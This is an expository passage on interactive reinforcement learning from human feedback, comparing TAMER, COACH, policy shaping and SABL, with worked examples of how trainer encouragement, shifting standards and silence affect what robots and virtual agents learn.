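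Unlike consolation, the owner's praise for the detour accurately signals that Fido's behaviour has improved. Someone who sees only the detour and the praise could mistake it for encouragement, because the owner is gentler with a weak learner. The praise still causes problems for the learners described so far. TAMER and the action-feedback learner both assume that the right feedback for a move depends only on the move and on what the trainer wants. If the same detour earns +0.5 in March and −0.5 in April, neither can distinguish a trainer with rising standards from a careless one.

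### The same step from three dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback on an action depends on the learner's past performance. Earlier studies had hinted that it does, because trainers often gave less feedback as training went on, but tired trainers would also give less feedback. The researchers therefore looked for a change from criticism to praise for the same action, which fatigue can't easily explain.

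People on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Participants read that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and watched an example of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs avoided them by a roundabout route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for shocks, scolding, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at zero.

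Everyone watched three walks that the researchers had programmed in advance. Only the first two differed between groups. The third was always an alright walk, so everyone saw the same first step in it.

| First two walks | Third walk | Mean feedback on its first step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Alright | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

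Feedback for the dog that had been bad differed from feedback for each of the other two (p < 0.01 for both), and feedback for those two did not differ significantly. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the praise, because +9.8 was only just significantly above zero on a one-sided test (p < 0.05). MacGlashan and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

So people do shift their standards, at least when someone has told them how good the learner is. It is less clear what they were responding to. A trainer who has scolded a dog during two walks across the green, and then sees it step aside, may praise it because she thinks it has listened to her. A dog that took the same detour all three times would have seemed to be ignoring her. Showing some participants the first two walks without letting them give feedback would separate praise for obedience from praise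 that depends on how well the dog had been doing.

The consistent feedback in Ho's thesis is also some evidence against a strong effect.

### Better or worse than the learner's average

The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of what the learner would do in that state under its current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the discounted sum the learner can expect if it takes action a and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of these values over the available actions, weighted by how often the learner chooses each one.

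Suppose a learner can choose among three actions worth 0, 4 and 10. A beginner that chooses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 averages 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.4. An expert that chooses them with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 averages 8.4.

| Action | Value | Advantage for the beginner | Advantage for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | −1.4 | −8.4 |
| Middle | 4 | +2.6 | −4.4 |
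| Best | 10 | +8.6 | +1.6 |

The middle action is worth 4 in both cases, but a trainer who sends advantages as feedback will praise the beginner for it and criticise the expert. Praise turns to criticism when the learner's average passes 4. If the learner keeps choosing the middle action 10% of the time, this happens once it chooses the best action more than 36% of the time.

Praise for the best action also shrinks as the learner adopts it, and reaches zero when the learner always takes that action. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that behaviour analysts give animal trainers much the same advice, which is to reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, punish it later, and gradually reduce praise for what the animal has learned. A trainer may therefore praise a mediocre action as part of a teaching plan rather than out of sympathy.

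The dog experiment fits this model only partly. A dog that always takes the same detour has an average equal to the value of the detour, so the advantage of its first step should be about zero, yet people gave it −18.3. They had seen what a good dog could do, and they seem to have judged this one by a higher standard than its own past performance. Under the model, the dog that got worse should also have received the harshest feedback, but it did not. The advantage function gives the right sign for both the improving dog and the deteriorating one, but people's standards clearly depended on more than the dog's average.

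### COACH, a learner that expects this kind of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward to expect and calculates how much better or worse each step went than expected. On average, this difference equals the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with the trainer's feedback.

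In the simplest version, the policy has one adjustable number θ for each action in each state, and actions with higher numbers get higher probabilities. Each update has four steps:

1. The learner picks an action at random, according to its current probabilities.
2. The trainer sends feedback f.
3. The learner works out which change in θ would make that action more likely, written ∇π(s, a), and divides it by the action's current probability π(s, a). The division stops frequent actions from gaining just because they get more updates.
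4. It multiplies the result by f and by a learning rate α, and adds it to θ.

The change in θ is α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), so θ stays the same when there is no feedback. With the learning rate α of 0.05 from the researchers' simulations, feedback f of +2.6 raises the beginner's probability of taking the middle action from 10% to about 12%. Feedback of −4.4 lowers the expert's probability from 10% to about 7%.

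If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the average update points in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. MacGlashan and colleagues use this to show that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve, although a very different policy may be better. The result requires feedback that matches the learner's current policy, which the trainer can't see and has to estimate from what the learner does. *Assessing Policy Updates*, a 2025 study, notes that researchers have paid less attention to whether users can tell if their feedback improved the policy than to how learners can use feedback.

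The result also requires the learner to give less weight to updates later in an attempt, but COACH weights them all equally. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show that this can lead COACH to choose the wrong action when the trainer sends plain rewards. In their example, going left eventually earns about 14, and going right earns about 10 straight away. With a discount factor below 0.6, the learner should go right, but COACH behaves as if there were no discounting and goes left. Shah, Halpern and colleagues accept the original convergence argument for advantage feedback.

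Their own variant, E-COACH, discounts later updates. They prove that it converges with advantages, with plain rewards, and with marks of 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. E-COACH credits each piece of feedback to every earlier action in the attempt, so if the feedback is a reward, the algorithm maximises the discounted sum and can end up in a positive circuit when praise is too generous. The proof for right-or-wrong marks doesn't rule this out, because it adds up the marks as if the task never ended.

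### From simulated trainers to a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulated grid, using three artificial trainers. Each algorithm did best with the kind of feedback that suited its assumptions.

| Simulated trainer's feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards at the goal, penalties on bad tiles | Learned well | Could fail | Did poorly unless feedback also reached earlier actions |
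| +1 for each right step, and a bonus at the goal | Failed because of positive circuits | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| Exact advantages | Still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Did best |

COACH also performed reasonably well with the first two trainers, which is useful if nobody knows how a real person will behave. But the trainer that gave advantages as feedback calculated them from the learner's actual policy, which no human could do, so the last row is weak evidence of how much better COACH would do with people.

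For the robot demonstrations, one of the researchers trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder. Every 33 milliseconds the robot chose one of five actions: move forwards, move backwards, rotate either way, or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller to send +1, −1 or +4. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program credited the feedback to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier, and gave gradually less weight to the actions before those. The weight halved about every half second for +1 and −1, but took nearly four minutes to halve for +4, so a single +4 rewarded almost everything the robot had done so far.

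With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The first three were following the ball, hiding from it, and keeping a certain distance from it. For the fourth, the trainer separately taught the robot to approach and then turn away from the ball and the cylinder, and it then went back and forth between them. For the fifth, the trainer taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. TAMER learned only the first three behaviours. The only trainer was an expert who had helped design COACH, so the results are evidence that the method works on a real robot, but not yet that it suits ordinary people.

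TAMER has difficulty with trainers who praise less over time. In one case, a trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rapid rewards, but later rewarded the same behaviour only once, and the robot started moving. TAMER had predicted a large reward, so the single reward lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving forwards. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely, so a trainer can praise less without weakening the behaviour. However, praise given out of sympathy for a wrong move also makes that move more likely, and withholding feedback later won't undo this.

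### Why this is not the whole of encouragement

The advantage model can't produce a general surplus of praise, because advantages always add up to zero when weighted by how often the learner takes each action. For the beginner, the sum is 0.8 × (−1.4) + 0.1 × 2.6 + 0.1 × 8.6 = 0. A trainer who sent exact advantages would give equal amounts of praise and blame over time, whatever the learner's level.

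These are amounts, however, not numbers of messages. The beginner above would receive praise for only a fifth of its moves, but a learner that usually makes passable moves and occasionally makes a terrible one would receive mostly mild praise. The 69.8% from Sophie's Kitchen is a share of messages, so it doesn't refute the model. The Tetris experiment is more of a problem for the model, because Knox and colleagues included the strength of each message and still found more praise than blame.

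Trainers may plausibly give surplus praise to a learner that improves quickly because their expectations lag behind its performance. If a trainer still expects an average of 1.4 from a learner that has reached 8.4, her feedback will average +7. Low expectations of robots in general would have the same effect, as Bartneck and colleagues suggested for the robot dog. But trainers in the dog experiment made the opposite error, expecting more of the steady dog than it had ever done.

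Praise for the worst available action is even harder to explain. An average can't be lower than its lowest value, so the worst action never has a positive advantage, even for a complete beginner. Turning to the oven with a spoon is probably close to the worst thing Sophie can do at the shelf. A trainer who praises it may be giving guidance, making a mistake or encouraging the robot, but isn't comparing that action with the robot's usual choices.

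MacGlashan and colleagues had the data to look for praise of this kind. One group of participants watched a dog trample the green tiles during two full walks and gave feedback on every step. Positive feedback for those steps would have been much better evidence of encouragement than praise for the detour, but the researchers published only the responses to the first step of the third walk.

Although COACH doesn't predict encouragement, it can still work with some. The convergence argument holds if the trainer adds any amount to her feedback, as long as it is the same for every action in a given state. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so the effects of the added feedback cancel out on average. If an owner adds 2 to her feedback for everything her dog does in the flowerbeds, the average direction of COACH's updates doesn't change.

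But the cancelling can take a while. With a bonus of +2, the beginner receives +0.6 for the worst action. If its probabilities stayed at their starting values, it would have about an 11% chance of picking that action ten times in a row. The real chance is higher, because the praise makes the action more likely each time. The robot version of COACH is less protected because it also credits earlier actions, so a trainer who is generous whenever the robot is in a bad state strengthens the actions that led there. No version can cancel a bonus that is given only for wrong moves.

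### Cobot and the users who stopped rewarding it

People may also respond to a competent learner by giving less feedback. In *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000) reported this among users of Cobot, a program in the text-based online world LambdaMOO. From May to October 2000, Cobot chose one of nine actions every few minutes, such as suggesting a topic, introducing two users or starting a word game called a roll call. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and the software also counted a hug as weak praise and a spanking as weak punishment.

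Over those five months, 254 users gave feedback on 3,171 of Cobot's 63,123 actions, or about 5%. Average reward fell over time, which in most applications would mean that the learner was getting worse. But users also gave less feedback in total, counting both praise and punishment.

Isbell and colleagues suggest that feedback declined because users grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed and because satisfied users no longer bothered to respond. Their best evidence for the second explanation comes from two dedicated trainers with clear preferences. User M, who responded to 594 actions, liked roll calls, and the policy that Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. User S preferred remarks about the mood of the room. Cobot learned what both users wanted, and both gave feedback less often as the months passed.

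The advantage model predicts the decline in praise. Say a roll call is worth 1 to M and anything else is worth 0. Two of the nine actions are roll calls, so for a Cobot that chooses at random, a roll call has an advantage of about 0.78. Under the policy learned for M, the advantage is 0.01. (Cobot blended the policies of everyone in the room, so M would have seen a less extreme change.)

The prediction is wrong for mistakes. The advantage of any other action falls from −0.22 to −0.99, so M should have punished Cobot's rare later mistakes much more severely than its early ones. But Isbell and colleagues describe satisfied users ignoring the occasional mistake. These users seem more likely to have stopped paying attention than to have raised their standards. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) describe a similar decline in several TAMER studies,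 where trainers gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later. They suggest that people get tired of pressing buttons.

Sophie's trainers, by contrast, gave more rewards over the first three quarters of training. The two results may be compatible, because advantages don't shrink steadily as the learner improves. Their average size, ignoring the sign, is 2.24 for the beginner in the example and 2.56 for the expert, but 0.61 for a learner that takes the best action 96% of the time and each of the others 2% of the time. A trainer who sends advantages might give more feedback while the learner is improving and little once it is reliable. Sophie's trainers had half an hour with a robot that was still learning, while M had months with a program that had already learned what M liked.

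### Correcting for standards that move

Recent work has returned to the problem with larger datasets. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still favours the 2017 solution, which treats feedback that depends on the learner's competence as an advantage instead of a reward. Ji and Chen (2025) take a different approach in *Pref-GUIDE* because they suspect that people reward a learner for trying at first and later expect results. This is close to what Thomaz and colleagues meant by encouragement.

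Ji and Chen used recordings of 50 people giving continuous feedback to learners in three visual games. They arranged short clips of play so that similar ones lay close together, coloured each clip by the feedback it had received, and found that neighbouring clips often had very different colours. They take this as support for the idea that trainers' standards shift. But the colours don't show when the feedback was given, and a distracted or inconsistent trainer would produce the same pattern. Comparing feedback on similar clips from the first and last minutes would have tested the idea directly.

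Their remedy doesn't depend on the cause. They compare every pair of clips in a run of ten consecutive clips, which covers about five seconds. The clip with the higher feedback is preferred, unless the difference is less than 5% of the scale, which counts as a tie. A model then learns to predict these preferences, and the learner uses that model as its reward once the trainer has left. When the feedback was of good quality, learners trained this way did better than those whose reward model had learned to predict the raw scores.

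In an invented example, a trainer is lenient early on, giving 0.6 for wandering and 0.9 for heading towards the treasure. Later she gives −0.3 and 0.2. She always prefers heading for the treasure, but 90% of the wandering happens early and 90% of the moves towards the treasure happen late. Over the whole session, wandering averages 0.51 and heading for the treasure only 0.27, so a learner trained on a model of the raw scores would learn to wander. Comparing clips within five seconds of each other ranks the two behaviours correctly in both periods, because the early leniency applies to both clips. But if she is lenient only at the moment of a wrong turn, and scores it higher than the good moves around it, the wrong turn will win those comparisons too.

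## Reading feedback as a judgement of the action

Scores and comparisons usually become rewards that a learner adds together. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method of the same name, with an algorithm called Advise that instead treats each signal from the trainer as fallible evidence of whether the last action was right. Advise never adds these signals into a sum of future rewards, so they can't create a positive circuit. The same is true of the action-feedback learner from the dog-training experiments.

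*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* groups policy shaping with COACH because both use feedback to change the policy without adding to the reward. COACH assumes that feedback compares an action with the learner's usual behaviour, whereas feedback in policy shaping only marks the action as right or wrong.

### How the votes add up

For each action a in each state s, the learner keeps a count Δ of positive votes minus negative votes. The designer also chooses a number C, the assumed probability that any one vote is correct. If the action was as likely to be right as wrong before anyone voted, the probability that it is right is now

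P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A right action gets a positive vote with probability C, and a wrong action gets one with probability 1 − C. Each positive vote therefore multiplies the odds that the action is right by C / (1 − C), and each negative vote divides them by the same factor. Opposite votes cancel, so the votes affect the odds only through the number of positive votes minus the number of negative ones.

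| Net positive votes | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.999 |

The learner also uses the task's own programmed rewards, through a form of Q-learning that gives each action a probability of being chosen. It multiplies that probability by the probability from the votes, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose Q-learning gives three actions equal probabilities, and one of them has two net positive votes. With C = 0.7, that action's chance of being chosen rises from 33% to 46%. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues used a stricter version that assumes only one action is right in each state, so a vote for one action counts against the others. That version raises the chance to 73%.

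A reviewer whose report NeurIPS published objected that counting votes turns them back into values. That is true in a sense, but Advise uses the count only to choose between actions in the state where the trainer voted, and doesn't pass votes back to earlier actions. Q-learning does pass a raised value back, which is how praise at the oven can make picking up the spoon look attractive.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer in small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method so that 0 matched a learner without a trainer and 1 was the best possible result. When the trainer voted on every action and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. A learner that converted the same votes into extra reward scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the trainer voted on half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored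 higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05) but not in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17, a difference well within the margin of error).

The learner that converted votes into reward could also get stuck in loops when votes were rare or unreliable. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost arrived, even though the simulated trainer did not give excess praise.

### Twenty-six people judge recorded games

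In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) replaced the simulated trainer with 26 volunteers from a university campus. Each volunteer played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised judging a recording of the game. They then judged recordings from two other boards, pressing "c" for "correct action" and "b" for "bad action". Pac-Man paused after every move to give them time. The experimenters had played the recorded games, winning some and losing others.

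Everyone judged the same moves, so differences in the results had to come from the votes. Cederborg and colleagues gave each person's votes to new learners, set C to 0.7, and let each learner play 1,000 games. Learners scored 500 points for a win, −500 for a loss, 10 for each food pellet and −1 for each step. All the learners eventually mastered the boards, so the average score over the 1,000 games mainly shows how quickly they learned.

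The simulated trainer had one policy that always won. It gave positive feedback for moves that matched this policy, negative feedback for moves that didn't, and no feedback in situations it had not encountered while learning.

| Source of votes | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People with open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
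| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

With open-ended instructions, people's votes helped the learner twice as much as the simulated trainer's on one board, and about three times as much on the other. Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better. When they looked at its votes, they found that it had voted against good moves because they belonged to a different way of winning, whereas people could approve of several ways. Some of what looks like excess praise in other experiments may also be a fair response to moves that a stricter scoring rule would reject.

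The published confidence intervals for the open-ended instructions are narrow (±1.08 and ±3.99 points), but they understate how much the result might change with other volunteers. They are based on counting 780 learning runs as separate samples, although the runs came from only 26 people, with 30 runs each.

This is good evidence that policy shaping works with human votes, but weak evidence about motivational feedback. The volunteers watched recordings, so they had no learner to encourage, much like the Tetris critics in the experiment by Knox and colleagues. Each key press was also explicitly a judgement of whether an action was correct. People who vote accurately under these conditions might still praise a struggling robot out of kindness. Cederborg and colleagues cite a separate button for motivation as one way to keep encouragement out of the votes, but their own experiment had no such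 button.

### What silence meant in Pac-Man

The volunteers were silent after about 30% of the moves. Cederborg and colleagues then tested whether instructions could change what silence meant. They divided the volunteers into two groups of 13 and had everyone judge the two recordings again, mirrored so that they looked new.

One group of volunteers was told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it had not made a mistake. They were to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better, and "c" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. The other group was told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it could have done better. They were to press "c" for reasonably good play and "b" only for serious mistakes.

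The learner lost 15 points on one board and 42 on the other when the first group was told that silence meant "no mistake", but only 3 on each when the second group was given the opposite instruction. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the larger drop, since both groups were judging the recordings for the second time. The learner probably ignored silence in this comparison. If so, the simplest explanation is that people in the first group left out approvals that it could have used.

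In a separate comparison, Cederborg and colleagues kept the votes from the open-ended instructions and changed only how the learner interpreted silence. Treating silence as approval improved its performance. Even when people had been told that silence would mean "could have done better", the learner performed better when it treated silence as approval. Zhang and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the learner did well only when its interpretation matched the instructions, but the original results don't support this.

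Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally use silence to approve, but they also found a less interesting explanation. Marking every recorded move "good" worked significantly better than marking every move "bad". The recorded player won some of its games, while a player choosing moves at random almost always dies, so marking every move "good" mostly trained the learner to copy a fairly competent player.

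Indiscriminate praise is therefore a reasonable teaching signal when the agent's behaviour is already decent. It would probably be a poor one for Sophie's first attempts at baking, when most of her moves are random.

### Working out what a trainer's silence means

A learner could also work out what silence means from each trainer's habits. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, based two algorithms on a simple model of a trainer. The trainer judges whether an action is right and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The probabilities of silence are then

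after a right action: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

after a wrong action: εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

A reward-focused trainer praises most right actions and stays silent after most wrong ones. With μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, she is silent after 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner starts out giving an action a 50% chance of being right, one silence should lower that chance to 14%. If the trainer instead punishes most wrong actions and stays silent after most right ones, with the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ swapped, the same silence should raise it to 86%.

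The simpler algorithm, SABL, needs the designer to specify these habits in advance. The other, I-SABL, infers them during training. Once praise and punishment have made the right action fairly clear in some situations, I-SABL checks whether the trainer's silences there tended to follow right or wrong actions. It uses the answer to interpret silence elsewhere, updates its guesses about the right actions, and repeats the process until the guesses stop changing. In each situation, it chooses the action with the highest value of

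α × (praise − punishment) + β × silences

Here β is negative if the trainer tends to stay silent after mistakes, and positive if she tends to stay silent after successes.

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online using the game where a dog chases rats, and recruited university students and people from dog-training communities. In one study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the right response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated feedback as numerical reward.

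Silence can't explain SABL's lead, because the version in this study assumed that trainers were equally likely to be silent after right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence. Positive circuits can't explain the lead either, because the dog's moves didn't affect where the next rat appeared. However, SABL used only the trainer's last signal after each move, whereas the reward-based learners added up repeated presses.

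In the other study, 26 people finished at least one session. I-SABL learned all the right responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. This is better evidence that interpreting silence helps, because the two algorithms differed mainly in whether they interpreted it. But the participants suited I-SABL unusually well. Only four had no experience of training dogs, and *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2014) found in the first study that people with more of this experience were more likely to be reward-focused.

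Across the two studies, trainers were reward-focused in 125 of 227 sessions and punishment-focused in only six. When Mechanical Turk workers later trained the same dog, about 85% of sessions were balanced, with feedback after most right and most wrong moves, so I-SABL would offer less benefit with those trainers.

Misinterpreting silence can be worse than ignoring it. In the longer journal article, Loftin and colleagues had a simulated reward-focused trainer teach a learner to reach a goal in a grid. I-SABL identified the intended behaviour after about 69 steps on average. SABL took about 153 steps when it ignored silence, and failed in most runs when it treated silence as approval.

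Treating silence as approval also worked best in the Pac-Man study. This is compatible with the grid result, because the recorded Pac-Man already played fairly well, while the learner in the grid began without knowing the goal. Ignoring silence is the only safe default for a designer who doesn't know how good the behaviour is or what the trainer's habits are.

### A trainer who praises freely

If a generous trainer withholds criticism because she dislikes scolding, I-SABL can learn that her silences follow mistakes and recover most of the missing criticism. It can't do this if her surplus of praise comes from sending every grade and adding encouraging votes, because then there are no silences to interpret.

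Some trainers show leniency by staying silent. One participant told Loftin and colleagues, "I allowed for mistakes in the beginning because the dog was 'new'", and described adding punishments once the dog had learned. Such a trainer wants to be kind to a beginner but doesn't praise its errors. I-SABL could still misjudge the change, because it assumes a trainer's habits stay the same. In the first study, ten of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused ended as balanced.

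A trainer who praises many wrong actions is harder to correct for. Suppose she votes on every action, praising 90% of right ones and 60% of wrong ones. In ten votes on a wrong action, she typically praises it six times and criticises it four times. The net count is +2, so Advise with C = 0.7 gives the action an 84% chance of being right.

Her criticism is stronger evidence than her praise. Criticism is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, while praise is only 1.5 times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. A learner that used these rates would calculate odds of 1.5⁶ / 4⁴, or about a 4% chance that the action is right. Advise uses the same C for praise and criticism, and I-SABL uses the same ε for both, so neither can make this adjustment.

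The algorithm in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) allows for trainers who praise actions that are not the best available, especially when the best one isn't obvious. This could help with honest praise for a near miss, but a trainer who consoles a robot may know that its action was wrong.

### Encouragement as a vote

Suppose Sophie turns to the oven with the spoon three times, and each time the trainer presses "good" to keep her going. Policy shaping prevents the worst result, because Sophie earns nothing extra by repeating a loop. If the trainer also praised the turn back to the shelf, Sophie might still go back and forth for a while, but only because each turn looked right.

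The votes would still mislead Sophie. With C = 0.7, three net positive votes give the turn about a 0.93 probability of being right, but the formula assumes that each vote is a separate judgement with its own chance of error. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Encouragement makes this problem worse, because a trainer who feels sorry for Sophie at the oven will probably feel sorry for her there next time. If all three votes have the same cause, they should count as no more than one vote, which would give 0.70. If the trainer would have praised any move at that point, the votes carry no information and the probability should stay at 0.50.

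The harm this does depends on the version of policy shaping. Suppose Sophie has three possible actions that Q-learning rates equally, and only turning to the oven has votes. In the version that Cederborg and colleagues describe, three encouraging votes raise the chance that she turns to the oven from 33% to 48%. Praise there can at most double an action's chance relative to an action without votes, because the probability calculated from the votes can rise only from 0.5 to 1. In the stricter version, where only one action can be right, the same votes raise the chance to 86%.

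The task's own rewards can then correct the mistake. With the Pac-Man study's settings, three misplaced votes are cancelled if the right action's estimated value exceeds the wrong one's by only about one point in the more forgiving version, or about four points in the stricter one. Winning the game is worth 500 points, so the learner should soon find differences of that size.

But this protection depends on a programmed reward. Without one, the learner has only the trainer's votes, and she has to cancel each encouraging vote with a negative one. She also has to cancel early praise that was fair at the time if her standards rise as the learner improves, which MacGlashan and colleagues found can happen.

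### Measuring the trainer's accuracy

A lower value of C makes misplaced praise less harmful, but it also weakens good advice. Griffith and colleagues found that when a trainer was right 80% of the time and the learner assumed 55%, the learner did little better than one without a trainer. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) therefore presents a method that estimates C during training. The method compares a trainer's votes with the learner's current estimate of which actions are right, which is based on both the learner's own experience and the votes. It then revises C according to how well the votes match that estimate, and repeats the process.

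In a simulated test with eight trainers, whose true accuracy ranged from 20% to 90%, the method correctly estimated each one's accuracy. A trainer who was right only 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner could reverse the less accurate trainer's votes.

The method gives each trainer one value of C for all situations, so it can miss a trainer who is unreliable only when she feels sorry for the learner. Suppose 80% of her votes concern ordinary states, where she is right 95% of the time, and 20% concern bad states, where she is right only 20% of the time because she keeps offering encouragement. Her overall accuracy is 0.8. If C is set to that value, three encouraging votes for a wrong action in a bad state give a probability of 0.98 that the action is right. With the correct value for bad states, 0.2, the same votes would give about 0.02.

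Yamagata and colleagues propose separate estimates for different groups of states as future work, partly to detect trainers who become unreliable only in certain situations. Each estimate would then be based on fewer votes, and the learner would still need evidence besides the trainer's votes to tell when she was being kind.

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends the approach by having the learner ask for votes after each attempt, only on the actions it is least sure about. This reduces trainers' work, but the method still estimates a single accuracy for each person. The study also used simulated trainers, whose mistakes were unrelated to sympathy.

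## Giving trainers separate buttons and a learner that responds

A trainer can supply that evidence herself if the interface gives her one way to grade the learner and another to encourage it. Thomaz and Breazeal tried this with Sophie, the robot cook, in their 2008 article *Teachable robots*. If trainers in the first study had praised Sophie to encourage her, trainers with a separate way to do so should have given her fewer positive rewards.

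### A channel for encouragement

Two later accounts of the experiment report that the rewards became less lopsided, but only one reports better learning. Cederborg and colleagues write that trainers who had a button for motivational messages used the evaluation channel less for encouragement, which brought their feedback closer to what the learning algorithm assumes and improved performance. MacQuarrie (2012), in a student's summary of the article, writes that the positive and negative rewards evened out when participants in a game could reward the robot itself instead of the general environment. Neither account gives the number of participants, the share of positive rewards or a statistical test, so neither shows how large the effect was.

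Thomaz co-wrote both the 2008 article and the paper by Cederborg and colleagues, so the claim about performance comes from someone who knew the data. But that paper mentions the experiment only as background, and the improvement may be an inference from the cleaner feedback. MacQuarrie reports faster learning for two other experiments in the 2008 article, so she would probably have reported it here too if the article had stressed it. The more even balance is therefore fairly well supported, but the improvement in learning remains in doubt.

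A more even balance of positive and negative rewards doesn't prove that trainers moved their encouragement to a separate channel. Suppose a trainer gives 70 positive and 30 negative rewards, all of them honest grades. If she then got a second channel for praise and sent 30 of the positive ones there, the reward channel would have 40 positive and 30 negative. The positive share would drop from 70% to 57%, even though she meant none of the rewards as encouragement.

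If the algorithm ignores the second channel, it should learn more slowly if those 30 messages were accurate grades, and faster if they were consolation for bad moves. A reliable gain in learning would therefore be good evidence that the praise had been misleading, which the balance alone can't show. Giving some trainers a second button with a neutral label would also help, since a button for motivation implies that the designers think of the other one as a grade.

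With two buttons, the trainer whose +0.5 at the oven combined a grade of −0.3 with 0.8 of encouragement could send the two separately. Only the −0.3 would then reach the update, so the entry for turning to the oven would fall to −0.09 instead of rising to 0.15, and Sophie would become less likely to turn there again. This works only if the trainer sends the grade. If she presses only the encouragement button, the entry stays close to zero, and Sophie learns neither to repeat the turn nor to avoid it.

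The designer also has to decide what the encouragement button does. Ignoring the message is safest for the learning algorithm, but trainers in the first study stopped clicking on objects when they noticed that the clicks changed nothing. They might abandon the button for the same reason and go back to encouraging the agent through the reward channel. A visible reaction that doesn't change the table of values, such as a smile, might keep them using the button.

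A learner's visible reactions can change the feedback people give. Thomaz also worked with Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face, and programmed it to look briefly happy after positive feedback and sad after negative feedback so that people would know it had received their feedback. But a sad face might make a kind trainer reluctant to give more negative feedback, as the dog's cry may have done in the experiments by Loftin and colleagues.

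### A click that means "use this next"

In the first version of the game, trainers often clicked on an object to suggest what Sophie should do next, and the algorithm took the click as a reward for what she had just done. Thomaz separated the two messages in a second version. Trainers still sent rewards as before, but they could now right-click on an object to mark it with a yellow square. Sophie waited for a hint before each action and then followed three steps:

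1. If the trainer has marked an object, Sophie picks at random among the available actions that involve it.
2. If the trainer has marked nothing, she picks at random among all the available actions, favouring those with higher entries in her table.
3. She carries out the action, receives any reward and updates the table as before.

At the start of an attempt, Sophie has seven possible moves. If the trainer marks the bowl, the only move left is to pick it up. The hint is never stored in the table as a number, so it can't raise the value of Sophie's previous move.

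A trainer can't ask for a turn with a click, because turning left or right involves no object. The trainer still has to teach turns with rewards, and they make up ten of the 28 actions in the recipe Thomaz prints.

Thomaz first tested how much guidance could help at best by having an expert train 20 agents, with and without guidance, following a strict protocol in each condition. She then had non-experts train Sophie. Guidance reduced the number of actions, the number of failed attempts and the time to the first success, and Sophie spent less of its time in irrelevant states. MacQuarrie puts the reduction in actions at 39%. The comparison with novices matters more for interface design because it shows that ordinary people can use a hint channel after only a general description of the task and the robot.

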